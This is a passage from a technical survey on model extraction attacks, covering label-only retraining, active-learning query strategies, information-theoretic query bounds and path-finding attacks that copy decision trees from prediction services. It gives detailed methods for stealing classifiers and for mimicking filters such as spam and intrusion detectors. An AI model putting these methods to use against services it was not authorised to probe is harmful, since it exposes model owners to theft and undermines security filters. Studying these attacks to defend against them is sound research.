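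They compared this with a simpler method that uses a single network and queries inputs for which the network's output is between 0.1 and 0.9. The simpler method can miss an entire region of positive inputs. In one test the positive inputs filled two separate triangles, and the initial random sample missed one of them. The network's output was close to zero throughout the missed triangle, so the method chose no inputs there in ten further rounds of queries and concentrated on the other triangle.

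The gain from using two networks varied by problem. On an artificial problem with 25 inputs, the error fell almost exponentially as the number of examples grew, much faster than with random examples. On a problem about overloads in a power grid, a single round of selective sampling reduced the error from 5.47% to 5.17% with 800 examples, and from 4.82% to 4.21% with 2,500.

Cohn and colleagues expected the advantage of choosing queries carefully to shrink for more complex models. A large network can be wrong in so many places that the networks that fit the answers so far may disagree almost everywhere until the attacker has learned the target well. By then, there is little left to gain.

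### Training a copy on the answers

Tramèr and colleagues applied these ideas to prediction services in their retraining attack. They trained a copy to fit the target's labels, hoping it would have nearly the same decision boundary, and tried three ways of choosing the inputs within a limit of m queries.

In uniform retraining, the attacker draws m inputs at random from the whole input space, queries them all and trains once. This method is a baseline and needs only one batch of queries.

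Line-search retraining uses the halving search to find inputs close to the target's boundary, then trains on all m inputs queried along the way. Unlike Lowd and Meek's attack, it never solves for the weights directly, so it can be used with any class of model. But it needs several adaptive queries to find each boundary point.

Adaptive retraining divides the budget into r rounds. With 1,000 queries and ten rounds, the attacker would proceed as follows:

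1. Query 100 random inputs and train a first copy.
2. Find 100 new inputs close to the copy's decision boundary. This takes no queries, since the attacker can run the copy themselves.
3. Query these inputs and retrain the copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget is used up.

Although Tramèr and colleagues took inspiration from Cohn and colleagues, adaptive retraining is closer to the single-network method that had missed a triangle. It picks inputs where one copy is uncertain, whereas selective sampling picks inputs where the models that fit the answers disagree. The random first round offers some protection, but if it misses a region that the target labels differently, later rounds may never query there.

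Whichever strategy the attacker uses, training on labels runs into the unknown scale of the weights. The usual loss for a logistic copy is

loss = ln(e^(t₁) + … + e^(t_c)) − t_y,

where t₁, …, t_c are the copy's logits and t_y is the logit of the class that the target returned. For the logits 2, 1 and −1, with the first class correct, the loss is 0.35. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.13 without changing the label. Once a copy gets every label right, larger weights always reduce the loss, so the loss has no lowest point. The attacker has to stop early or penalise large weights, and this choice, not the target, determines how confident the copy is.

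*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) describes a label-only attack on deep networks. The attack first reconstructs the hidden layers by other methods. In its last step, it fits the output layer by logistic regression on the target's labels, with a very weak penalty on the weights. The paper notes that the resulting coefficients may differ from the target's.

It also describes a problem with retraining a copy that has many classes. If the target never returned a certain class during the attack, an attacker might set that class's weights to zero. Its logit is then always zero, which is the highest value whenever the other logits are all negative, so the copy predicts a class for which it has no examples. The attacker needs either to check that every class has appeared or to restrict the copy to the ones that have.

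### Query counts by type of model

Tramèr and colleagues tested the strategies on most of the targets they had already copied by equation solving. In the following table, the score-based query counts come from those earlier attacks, and all counts are averages over several data sets.

| Target | Queries with labels | Agreement | Queries with scores | Agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 827 | over 99% | 41 | 100% | 20 |
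| Softmax regression | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 260 | 100% | 100 |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 108,200 | 99.16% test, 98.24% uniform | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 20 |

For two-class logistic regression, the figure of 827 comes from adaptive retraining, the best of the three strategies. Lowd and Meek's attack did worse on small budgets because they run out before the attacker has searched along every feature. With a large enough budget, it was clearly the most efficient method, needing about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, or 50 times as many as equation solving.

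Adaptive retraining also worked better against services that transform their inputs. If a service converts a category such as occupation into a set of yes-or-no inputs, the attacker can't move those inputs gradually towards the boundary, and Lowd and Meek's attack fails. Tramèr and colleagues found that this conversion hardly affected the accuracy of adaptive retraining.

For softmax regression, adaptive retraining was again the best strategy, but line searches did no better than random queries. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because the searches have to be split among several boundaries. A ten-class model can have up to 45 boundaries, one for each pair of classes. The copies also agreed with their targets more often on test data than on uniform inputs, which suggests that real examples tend to lie far from the boundaries.

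When the interface returns only labels, the attacker doesn't need to know whether the target is a softmax regression or a one-versus-rest model. The previous section's shortcut based on ratios of probabilities didn't work for one-versus-rest models, but both kinds of model return the class with the largest logit as the label.

For neural networks, neither line searches nor adaptive retraining did much better than random queries. This fits the warning from Cohn and colleagues about complex models, but does not show that their explanation is correct. The copies were also less accurate than those from equation solving, even after 100 queries per parameter.

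The figure of "up to 100 times" therefore exactly matches the 2016 measurement for softmax regression. The log-ratio method would increase the factor. For two-class models, the factor was between 20 and 50, depending on the attack.

For networks, the ratio of 20 understates the advantage of scores, because the label-only copies never reached the same agreement. On the census network, equation solving reached 98.68% test agreement with one query per parameter and 99.89% with two. Label-only extraction averaged 99.16% with 100 queries per parameter. A fairer comparison, at equal agreement, would therefore give a ratio between 50 and 100. This estimate is rough because it compares one network with an average over several.

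None of these attacks was expensive. At Amazon's 2016 price, copying a two-class model from labels would have cost about 8 cents, a softmax model $2.60 and a neural network $10.82. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network would save money, since a customer who needed fewer than 108,200 predictions could buy them for less. But the price might still be very low for someone trying to evade an intrusion detector.

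### Designing queries for linear targets

Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the 2016 label-only query counts for linear classifiers with query synthesis, a branch of active learning that exploits the attacker's freedom to invent inputs.

They used a method by Alabdulmohsin and others. Like selective sampling, it keeps track of the weight vectors that fit all the answers so far, but it constructs useful inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. At each step the attacker computes an approximate description of the remaining weight vectors and designs an input whose label will rule out many of them. A single synthesised query can narrow down a combination of all the weights, whereas a line search along one feature narrows down only one.

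Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure success by geometric error, the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors after both are scaled to length 1 to remove the unknown scale. For a target with 64 inputs and no bias, 900 queries reduced this error to 0.0001 or less. That is about 14 queries per weight, compared with one if the interface had returned logits or confidence scores. At Amazon's price, the attack would have cost 9 cents.

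The experiments stopped when the error fell below the chosen threshold. A real attacker could not do this, because measuring the error requires the true weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also tried stopping when the copy no longer changed from one query to the next, and got similar results.

Lowd and Meek's attack did much worse than query synthesis in the same tests. On the 64-input data, it took 1,879 queries and left a geometric error of 0.665, so the recovered weights pointed about 39 degrees away from the true ones. On inputs spread evenly in all directions, this copy would give the wrong label about 22% of the time. For a classifier of breast tumours, the attack used over 900 queries and left an error of 0.162, while query synthesis reached an error below 0.0001 with 400.

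These results are hard to reconcile with those of 2016, in which Lowd and Meek's attack was the most efficient method for large budgets. Small weights may partly explain the difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the attack needs more queries as the smallest weight shrinks relative to the others, while the synthesis method does not. The 64 inputs are pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, and those near the corners are nearly always blank, so their weights are probably very small. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack only on two-class data sets, which did not include the digits.

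Geometric error is also a limited measure of the copy because, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede, it often has no direct relation to how well a classifier performs on real data. For example, a large error in the weight of a pixel that is always blank doesn't change how any real picture is classified.

### Kernel machines

Support vector machines are classifiers that place the boundary between two classes so that the margin is as wide as possible. A kernel support vector machine computes a score from stored training examples, as kernel logistic regression does, but in its standard form it returns only the sign of that score. Because it produces no probabilities for an equation solver to use, an attacker has to work with labels even if the service reveals everything the model outputs.

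Some kernel machines are linear classifiers on transformed features. With a single input x and the kernel (xx′ + 1)², for example, the score is a weighted sum of x², √2·x and a constant. Tramèr and colleagues therefore proposed running Lowd and Meek's attack on the transformed features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that the attacker can only query combinations of features that some real input produces. Lowd and Meek's attack changes one feature while holding the others fixed, but here x² can't change unless √2·x changes too.

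This approach can't work for the more common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, described in the previous section, because its equivalent linear classifier has infinitely many features. Tramèr and colleagues used retraining instead. They found the kernel's constant γ by trial, just as an attacker can find an unknown model class. Adaptive retraining was again the best of the three strategies and, on average, passed 99% agreement with 2,050 queries, the largest budget they tried. The boundary here is curved, so curvature alone can't explain the poor results of adaptive retraining on neural networks.

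Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed how the attacker chooses queries. Their version, extended adaptive training, adds one input at a time:

1. Generate a set of random inputs and compute the current copy's score for each, which takes no queries.
2. Query only the input whose score is closest to zero.
3. Retrain the copy with the new answer and start again.

They also reran the original adaptive retraining for comparison:

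| Data set | Original: queries | Original: accuracy | One at a time: queries | One at a time: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Census income | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report a 5- to 224-fold improvement with comparable accuracy, but on three of the four data sets the new copies were clearly less accurate. The new copy of the mushroom classifier was wrong on 5.5% of inputs, compared with 1.5% for the copy made by the original method. The original method might have needed far fewer queries to reach this lower accuracy, so the query savings on these three data sets may be much smaller than reported.

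The new method was better on both counts only for the census data, and this result accounts for the factor of 224. The result is surprising because 48 labels are fewer than the data set's input features. One possible explanation is that the target gives most people the same label, so even a crude copy is usually right.

The reason for the savings isn't entirely clear either. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute them partly to measuring uncertainty on the copy, whereas they say the original method uses queries for line searches. But Tramèr and colleagues describe adaptive retraining as choosing inputs near the copy's boundary, which would not require such searches. Retraining after every answer may account for more of the gain. Inputs chosen in a large batch are likely to duplicate one another, because the attacker picks them all before learning anything from the first. Cohn and colleagues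 found in their experiments with selective sampling that smaller, more frequent batches reduced the error.

### Linear targets in 2026

Linear classifiers are now common as the last stage of larger systems. For example, a frozen language model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a linear classifier then decides whether the text is toxic. Anyone who can query the classifier with embeddings, or compute them from texts, can treat it as an ordinary linear target with a few hundred inputs.

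Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, tested extraction on four targets of this kind, each with 384 inputs, along with two image classifiers and one that predicts income. All seven targets and their copies were two-class logistic regressions. The label-only attacks closely resembled those from 2016. One drew random queries from a pool of held-out examples instead of the whole input space. The other, a published method called ActiveThief, chose the queries the current copy was least certain about.

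Gaikwad compared these with an interface that returns a counterfactual along with the label. The counterfactuals reduced the number of queries by a factor of up to 200 compared with ActiveThief. With one query, the attacker gets both the direction of the weights and the boundary point, which took eleven queries to find by halving.

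## Why labels cost more queries than scores

### Counting bits

A label from a two-class model carries at most one bit of information. With c classes the limit is log₂(c) bits, or about 2.3 bits for five classes and 3.3 for ten. A confidence score can carry about 17 bits if it is given to five decimal places, as on BigML, and about 53 bits if it is given to 16 significant digits, as on Amazon.

These limits put a minimum on the number of queries in a label-only attack. Fixing k parameters to b bits each means picking one of 2^(k·b) combinations. After q queries the attacker has seen one of at most c^q sequences of labels, and each sequence leads to one copy. If there are fewer sequences than combinations, some targets have no copy that matches them, so the attacker needs

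q ≥ k · b / log₂(c).

The minimum is the same for adaptive queries as for queries fixed in advance, and extra computing power can't lower it.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used labels to copy a classifier with 64 inputs and no bias. Labels don't reveal the scale of the weights, so 63 unknown numbers remain. The copy's geometric error was 0.0001. Specifying each number to that precision takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits, or about 837 bits in all. A stricter calculation, based on how many patches of that radius it takes to cover the surface of a 64-dimensional sphere, gives about 840 bits.

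The attack used 900 labels, so it drew more than 0.9 bits from each one, and no method that works for every target could reach the same accuracy with many fewer. An equation solver needs one score per parameter, or 65 for a model with 64 inputs and a bias. The ratio of 900 to 65 is about 14, close to b, the 13.3 bits of precision per weight. Even a label-only attack that wastes almost no queries needs roughly b times as many as an equation solver, because each label gives at most one bit of the information that a score provides in a single query.

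Each of Amazon's scores has 53 bits, but learning from labels doesn't take 53 times as many queries, because equation solving uses more bits than it needs. Sixteen scores could in principle carry 840 bits, but they give fewer equations than unknowns, so the attacker can't solve for the weights. The extra bits make the copy more accurate, and copies made from scores matched their targets' probabilities to nine decimal places.

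When inputs are spread evenly in all directions, two classifiers with a geometric error of 0.0001 between them disagree on about 0.003% of inputs. Geometric error is therefore different from the share of mislabelled inputs, though the two are easy to confuse.

The count also predicts how the number of queries should grow with precision. Going from two decimal places to three multiplies the number of bits by 1.5, and going from three to four multiplies it by 1.33. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that their query counts often grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 as the error fell exponentially, which matches the prediction if each of their steps cut the error tenfold.

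### The cost of poorly chosen queries

The label-only attacks of 2016 were much further from the minimum. The two-class logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues copied had 41 parameters on average. Agreement of 99% corresponds to about seven bits per parameter, so the minimum is around 290 labels. Adaptive retraining took 827, about 20 times as many queries as equation solving. The coarseness of labels accounts for a factor of about 7, and the choice of queries for a factor of about 3.

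For the five-class census model, the label-only attack used 53,000 queries, 500 times the 106 scores that the log-ratio method requires. The labels depend on 423 numbers: 106 differences from a reference class for each of the other four classes, less one for the unknown scale. Reaching 99.9% agreement takes roughly ten bits per number, or 4,230 bits in total. Near a boundary, a label usually decides between only two classes, so an attacker can realistically expect at most one bit per query. At that rate, the attack would need 4,230 queries, so the coarseness of labels accounts for a factor of about 40. The remaining factor of about 12 arises because the queries yielded less than one bit each on average. Both factors are rough, since agreement translates only loosely into bits and the attack may not have needed all of the 100 queries per parameter it used.

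Random queries yield little information because the attacker can already predict most of the labels. If a copy agrees with the target on 99% of inputs, the label of another random input carries on average no more than 0.08 bits. Halving the remaining error takes about one more bit per parameter. With 64 parameters, that means at least 800 random queries, although 64 perfectly chosen ones would carry as much information. The next halving takes nearly twice as many random queries, because the copy now predicts even more of the labels, but still only 64 well-chosen ones. The number of random queries therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the attacker will accept, while the number of well-chosen queries grows with log(1/ε).

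### Bounds for a target inside the class

Learning theory formalizes this reasoning with bounds on the number of labelled examples a learner needs. Learning is called passive when the examples are random and active when the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. The bounds measure the size of a model class by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. In the rest of this section, d is the VC dimension.

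Extraction with the right model class is realizable. For random queries to a linear classifier in this setting, *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the standard result. A sample of about

(d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labels is enough, up to a constant factor, for every classifier that fits them all to have an error of at most ε. The symbol δ stands for the chance that the sample turns out to be unrepresentative. Without the logarithms this is d/ε, and for some distributions of inputs no passive method can do substantially better.

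At ε = 0.01, d/ε is 100 · d, or 100 queries per parameter for a linear model. The 2016 attack used the same number of queries per parameter to copy softmax regressions and neural networks. The two figures agree only in order of magnitude. The bound omits constants and logarithms. The softmax copies had about a tenth of the error that ε = 0.01 allows, and the attackers chose their queries adaptively. The neural networks are a closer comparison, because random queries did about as well as any others and the copies were wrong on 1.76% of uniform inputs. But a network's VC dimension does not simply equal its number of parameters, and these networks had more than two classes.

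For active learning, the cost depends on how scattered the remaining uncertainty is. The usual measure is the disagreement coefficient, written θ. Take all the models that differ from the target on at most a share r of inputs, and find the share of inputs on which any two of them disagree. Divide that share by r. The coefficient is the largest value that this ratio takes for any r:

θ = max over r of P(some two models within r of the target disagree) / r.

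Take the spam filter with scores from 0 to 100 and a threshold of 50. Filters that label at most 1% of messages differently from it have thresholds between 49 and 51. They disagree only within that range, which holds 2% of messages, so θ is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. For linear classifiers without a bias and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Hanneke gives a θ between (π/4)√d and π√d, where d is the number of features. With 64 features, θ is between about 6 and 25. It is larger than for a threshold because a boundary in many dimensions can tilt in many directions, and each tilt changes the labels of different inputs.

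The coefficient θ can be very large when the target seldom returns one of its classes. Suppose a filter blocks only messages that score inside one narrow interval, which covers a share w of all messages. Hanneke shows that θ is then the larger of 1/w and 4. If w is 1%, an attacker needs about 100 random queries to find a blocked message, and can then locate the ends of the interval with two binary searches.

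Hanneke proved that the selective sampling of Cohn and colleagues needs about θ · d · log(1/ε) labels. At any stage, the candidates that fit the answers so far disagree on some share P of inputs, and the attacker queries a random sample from that region only. After about θ · d queries, leaving logarithms aside, the result for random samples guarantees that every remaining candidate is wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of the region, and so on at most P/(2θ) of all inputs. By the definition of θ, models that close to the target disagree on at most θ · P/(2θ) = P/2 of all inputs. Each round of about θ · d queries therefore halves the region of disagreement, and log₂(1/ε) rounds shrink it to ε.

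With its constants included, the theorem's bound is too loose to predict query counts. For 64 inputs and the most favourable value of θ, it guarantees the accuracy of the 900-query copy only after more than 250,000 queries. Some of the excess comes from slack in the proof and some from the method. Selective sampling skips labels that the attacker can infer, but it doesn't rank the other inputs by how informative they are, as Hanneke (2011) points out in *Activized Learning*. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite more selective methods for linear classifiers that need only about d · log(1/ε) labels when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve.

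Active learning doesn't always help. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) notes that θ can be as large as 1/ε, in which case the active bound is no better than the passive one. For decision trees, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on θ. Much less is known for neural networks. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) bounds θ only under extra conditions and leaves a fuller investigation to future work. Adaptive retraining did not save queries on neural networks in 2016, and the theory gives no reason to expect that it would have.

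Hanneke and Yang (2014) prove in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that even for linear classifiers, with two or more inputs, the worst distribution forces any active learner to request at least about 1/ε labels. For example, if 1/ε equally likely points lie on a circle and the target labels them all negative, a straight line can separate any one point from the others. Each point therefore has a candidate classifier that labels only that point positive. Querying a point rules out only that point's candidate, so the learner has to query every point to rule them all out.

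An attacker has two ways around this. First, the attacker can usually make up inputs, whereas the theorem assumes that queries come from a given pool. Far outside the circle, a linear classifier labels about half of all inputs positive, so a few queries there find both labels and a halving search can begin. Second, the attacker can skip verifying that the copy is accurate. In the circle example, a copy that labels everything negative is accurate enough from the start, and the 1/ε queries only confirm this. *Activized Learning* describes a theorem by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan that generalizes this. If the learner needn't verify its result, then for any class of finite VC dimension and any fixed distribution, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than a given passive method for every nontrivial target.

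### When no model in the class fits

In the agnostic case, even the best model in the attacker's class disagrees with some of the answers. The share of inputs on which it does so is written ν, and ε now measures how much worse the copy is than this best model. The cost rises steeply:

| Setting | Queries, roughly | d = 64, ε = 0.01 | d = 64, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable, random queries | d/ε | 6,400 | 64,000 |
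| Realizable, chosen queries | d · ln(1/ε) | 295 | 442 |
| Agnostic with ν = 0.02, random queries | d(ν + ε)/ε² | 19,200 | 1,344,000 |
| Agnostic with ν = 0.02, chosen queries | dν²/ε² + d · ln(1/ε) | 551 | 26,042 |

The table leaves out constants, θ and most logarithmic factors, so the growth from one column to the next is more informative than the individual numbers. For ten times the accuracy, a careful attacker needs 1.5 times as many queries in the realizable case and almost 50 times as many in the agnostic case.

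The ε² comes from random fluctuation. To find the best model, the attacker has to distinguish an error rate of ν from one of ν + ε. After n random examples, a measured error rate typically fluctuates by about √(ν/n), which falls below ε only when n exceeds ν/ε². Choosing queries saves labels because near-best models disagree on only about a fraction θν of inputs, and the attacker can skip the rest. Multiplying the dν/ε² labels that passive learning needs by that fraction gives θdν²/ε².

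According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, lower bounds match the passive formula up to logarithmic factors, and match the active one except for θ. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) closed this gap by removing θ from the leading term for every model class. The ratio of that term to its passive counterpart is proportional to ν, so with ν = 0.02, active learning needs about 50 times fewer queries at high accuracy. In general, no method can avoid the ν²/ε² growth.

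The first general algorithm for this setting to improve on passive learning was A², short for "agnostic active", by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford. As Hanneke describes it, the algorithm changes selective sampling so that one contrary answer never eliminates a model:

1. Start with every model in the class as a candidate, and query random inputs from the region where candidates disagree.
2. For each candidate, compute a range that very probably contains its true error rate in that region.
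3. Discard a candidate only if the bottom of its range lies above the top of some other candidate's range.
4. Once the region of disagreement has shrunk by half, set the old answers aside and sample afresh from the smaller region.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) points out that keeping track of the candidates is brittle, since one modelling failure or numerical shortcut can permanently exclude the best model. The paper's algorithm never discards a model. For each input, it finds the model that best fits the answers so far and the best one that gives this input the opposite label. If the two fit almost equally well, it requests the label. If the alternative fits much worse, it requests the label only with a small probability p, and counts the answer 1/p times to make up for the similar inputs it skipped.

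The 2016 retraining attack doesn't use this machinery, and doesn't need it against a target of known type. Extraction becomes agnostic when the attacker has the wrong model class, doesn't know how the service transforms its inputs, or receives noisy answers. Amazon, for example, bins its inputs. A copy that ignores the bins would still disagree with the target after any number of queries, but an attacker who finds the bin edges returns to the realizable case. Ordinary learners rarely have this option, because no exact formula generated their data. When the answers are noisy, the target itself can remain the best-fitting model, so the attacker can still recover it with more queries. Some services add noise deliberately as a defence.

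An attacker who doesn't know the class can also choose a very large one. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if the layer is wide enough, so ν can be close to zero, but d is then much larger. Tramèr and colleagues fitted a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 111,005 parameters to the census softmax model. As described earlier, it was a worse copy than the softmax one despite using ten times as many queries.

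This result is weaker evidence about label-only attacks than it may seem, because the attackers used confidence scores. The 5,300 queries gave them 21,200 independent numbers for 111,005 unknowns, so many networks fitted the answers exactly. The result is also weak evidence about the agnostic bounds, since the network's class was too large rather than too small. It does show that parameter counts can be a poor guide to how many queries an approximate copy needs. The network came within half a percent of the target with one query for every 21 parameters, presumably because the function it had to imitate was simple.

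### Why the copy is nearly complete but not exact

Suppose an attacker knows that the spam filter passes a message scoring 49.9 and blocks one scoring 50.1. Every threshold between those scores fits the answers. More queries narrow the range but never reduce it to a single value. The same holds for a linear classifier in many dimensions. Unless a queried input lies exactly on the boundary, slightly different weights would produce the same labels, whereas enough exact scores determine the weights exactly.

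As in selective sampling, a copy that fits the labels can be wrong only where two models that fit them disagree. For a well-sampled linear classifier, that region is a thin band around the decision boundary. If the true threshold is 50 and the copy's is 50.05, the copy misclassifies only messages that score between the two. Agreement therefore climbs quickly to about 99% and then slowly. With random queries, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about ten times as many labels, and the attacker could have predicted nearly all of them.

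Much of the copy's remaining error doesn't show up on realistic test data, because few real examples seem to fall inside the band where the copy is wrong. For softmax models, Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the wide margins that training leaves between classes. The lower error on realistic data helps an attacker who wants free predictions on ordinary inputs, but not a spammer, who needs the copy to be right where its errors are concentrated.

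### Learning from averages

The bounds so far assume that the attacker can find a model that fits the labels. For deep networks, that search may be the main obstacle. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem from *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) about algorithms that learn from statistical queries. Unlike a query to a prediction interface, a statistical query returns an average over many inputs, with a small error. For example, it might return how often the label is positive when the first feature exceeds 0.5. The algorithm never uses an individual label. Ordinary training is close to this because it adjusts the weights using averages over batches of examples.

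Das and colleagues prove that networks with random weights and neurons that output only a sign become exponentially harder to learn with depth. Each layer makes similar inputs less alike. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, their correlation is about 0.33 after one wide random layer, 0.22 after two and 0.14 after three. After many layers, the label has almost no correlation with any simple property of the input, and what remains is smaller than the errors in averages estimated from examples. An attacker who trains a copy of such a network on random queries would need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

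The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who uses individual answers. A parity function, for example, takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if an odd number of the inputs in some hidden subset are 1. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all input combinations, so averages barely help to tell the 2ⁿ candidates apart, and learning from statistical queries takes exponentially many of them. But an attacker can find the subset with n label-only queries, each setting one input to 1 and the others to 0. The label is 1 if that input belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each label therefore gives one bit, the most that the counting argument allows.

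The halving search also relies on individual answers at chosen points, as do attacks that trace where single neurons switch on and off. The theorem doesn't cover such attacks, although researchers have constructed other networks that are hard to extract even from logits. The theorem also concerns networks with random weights, and trained networks may well be easier to imitate. The 2016 networks were trained and had only one hidden layer, so their 99% agreement doesn't conflict with the theorem.

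## Decision trees and forests

A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests, such as whether an income is above 30,000, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. The tests divide the input space into regions, one for each leaf. All the inputs in a region get the same score, so an attacker can't solve for the tests' thresholds as they would for the weights of a logistic regression.

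Suppose a lender's tree has a single test. Applicants with incomes above 30,000 get a repayment probability of 0.83, and everyone else gets 0.41. Queries at 45,000 and 46,000 both return 0.83, as does every other query above the threshold, because the value depends on how the training examples in that leaf turned out. Only a query on the other side of the threshold returns a different value.

### The score as an identifier

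Tramèr and colleagues instead use the score to distinguish leaves. Two leaves seldom have exactly the same score, so the label and score together can serve as an identifier for the leaf that an input reached. Their path-finding attack varies one feature at a time and checks whether the identifier changes.

Their example is a tree that tests an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour:

1. Query an object of size 50 that is red. The answer identifies leaf 2.
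2. Keep the colour and change the size to 0, then to 100. The answers identify leaves 1 and 5, so there is at least one threshold on each side of 50. Halving searches find thresholds at 40 and 60, using about six queries each for a precision of 1.
3. Return to size 50 and try the other colours. None of them leads to leaf 2. Blue and green each lead to a different leaf, while yellow and orange share one.
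4. Record the conditions for leaf 2: the size is above 40 and no more than 60, and the colour is red.
5. Use the other leaves found along the way as new starting points, for example with the queries (40, red) and (50, blue). Stop when there are no unvisited leaves.

The attack finds every leaf if every leaf has a different identifier and no two thresholds on the same feature are closer together than the precision of the search. When the attack has visited a leaf on one side of a test, varying the feature used in that test moves the query to the other side, where it reaches another leaf. The attack therefore explores both branches of every test.

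For a tree with m leaves, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to

m · (d_cat · v + d_num · m · t),

where d_cat is the number of categorical features, v the number of values each can take, d_num the number of numerical features, and t the number of halvings needed to locate a threshold. The second m is there because, in the worst case, all the tests use the same feature and the attacker has to find all its thresholds again from every leaf. If every feature is a yes-or-no question, the bound shrinks to O(m · d) for d features, since the attacker only has to flip each feature once at each leaf.

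Extracting a real tree takes far fewer queries than the worst case. The attack took 1,722 queries on a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves and 11 features, whereas the formula would give about 74,000 if all the features were numerical and each threshold took ten halvings.

### Leaving features blank

Path-finding wastes queries near the top of the tree. Every leaf's conditions include the first test, so the attacker rediscovers that test from each leaf. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this on BigML, which accepted incomplete queries. If a query left out the feature needed for the next test, BigML returned the prediction for the node it had reached.

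The attacker can then work from the top of the tree down. A query with every feature blank returns the prediction at the first test. The attacker fills in features one at a time until one moves the query further down, finds that test's threshold or categories, and repeats the process on each branch. BigML made this easier by listing the features involved in each prediction, including the missing one at which the query had stopped.

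Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public. The agreement columns list test agreement first, then uniform agreement.

| Tree | Leaves | Different identifiers | Queries, all features filled in | Agreement | Queries, blanks allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100%, 100% | 29,609 | 100%, 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45%, 86.40% | 4,013 | 100%, 100% |
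| Happiness survey (GSS) | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98%, 99.61% | 2,752 | 100%, 99.65% |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13%, 99.90% | 4,081 | 99.81%, 99.99% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20%, 100% | 21,808 | 99.70%, 100% |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100%, 100% | 1,150 | 100%, 100% |
| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100%, 100% | 1,788 | 100%, 100% |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100%, 100% | 7,390 | 100%, 100% |

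Using blanks reduced the number of queries by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3 on every tree except the steak survey. There was no saving on that tree because the version without blanks did not find many of the leaves and stopped early.

The low scores in the table come from duplicate identifiers. If the two ends of a search fall in different leaves with the same label and score, the attacker sees no change and misses the test between them and any branch reachable only through it. The steak tree has 193 leaves but only 28 different identifiers. BigML's data set for it has 430 records, about two per leaf, and a score based on two or three records can take only a few values. Rounding the scores creates more duplicates. The last two trees in the table predict quantities instead of classes, so their leaves almost always have different outputs.

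When queries could leave features blank, the attack perfectly copied even the tree trained on the steak survey, which surprised Tramèr and colleagues. BigML's list of features probably helped, because it revealed a test even when the leaves on either side of it looked the same.

The researchers also attacked BigML's live service, using a second account to copy a German Credit tree. The query counts matched those in the table, and the version of the attack that left no features blank took about 17 minutes.

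Scores may be unnecessary for this purpose on other services. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Google and Microsoft as revealing the leaf that each query reached. However, the two services did not reveal the intermediate points, which the top-down version needs.

### Trees that return only labels

When the interface returns only labels, leaves with the same label share an identifier, so path-finding fails. Tramèr and colleagues did not test label-only attacks on trees. They doubted that retraining would work well, because the usual training algorithms are greedy, choosing the test that looks best at each point without revising it later.

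In theory, labels are enough to extract a decision tree. In 1992 Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour proposed an algorithm for trees with yes-or-no features and two labels. It rewrites the tree as a weighted sum of parity functions, the odd-or-even functions of the previous section. This is a Fourier transform that uses parity functions instead of waves.

Take a tree that returns +1 if two features are both 1, and −1 otherwise. Let P₁ be +1 if the first feature is 0 and −1 if it is 1, let P₂ be the same for the second feature, and let P₁₂ be their product. The tree is then equal to

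−½ − ½P₁ − ½P₂ + ½P₁₂.

For the input (1, 1), P₁ and P₂ are −1 and P₁₂ is +1, so the sum is +1, as it should be. Each weight is twice the share of inputs on which the tree and the parity agree, minus 1. The tree matches P₁₂ on three of the four possible inputs, so the weight of P₁₂ is ½. An attacker can therefore estimate any weight from the labels of random inputs.

With d features there are 2^d parities, far too many to check one by one. But as Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) explain in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees*, the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than m for a tree with m leaves. Only a limited number of them can be large, and the attacker can ignore the rest:

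1. Choose the share of errors to allow, ε, and ignore all weights smaller than ε/m. At most m²/ε weights remain.
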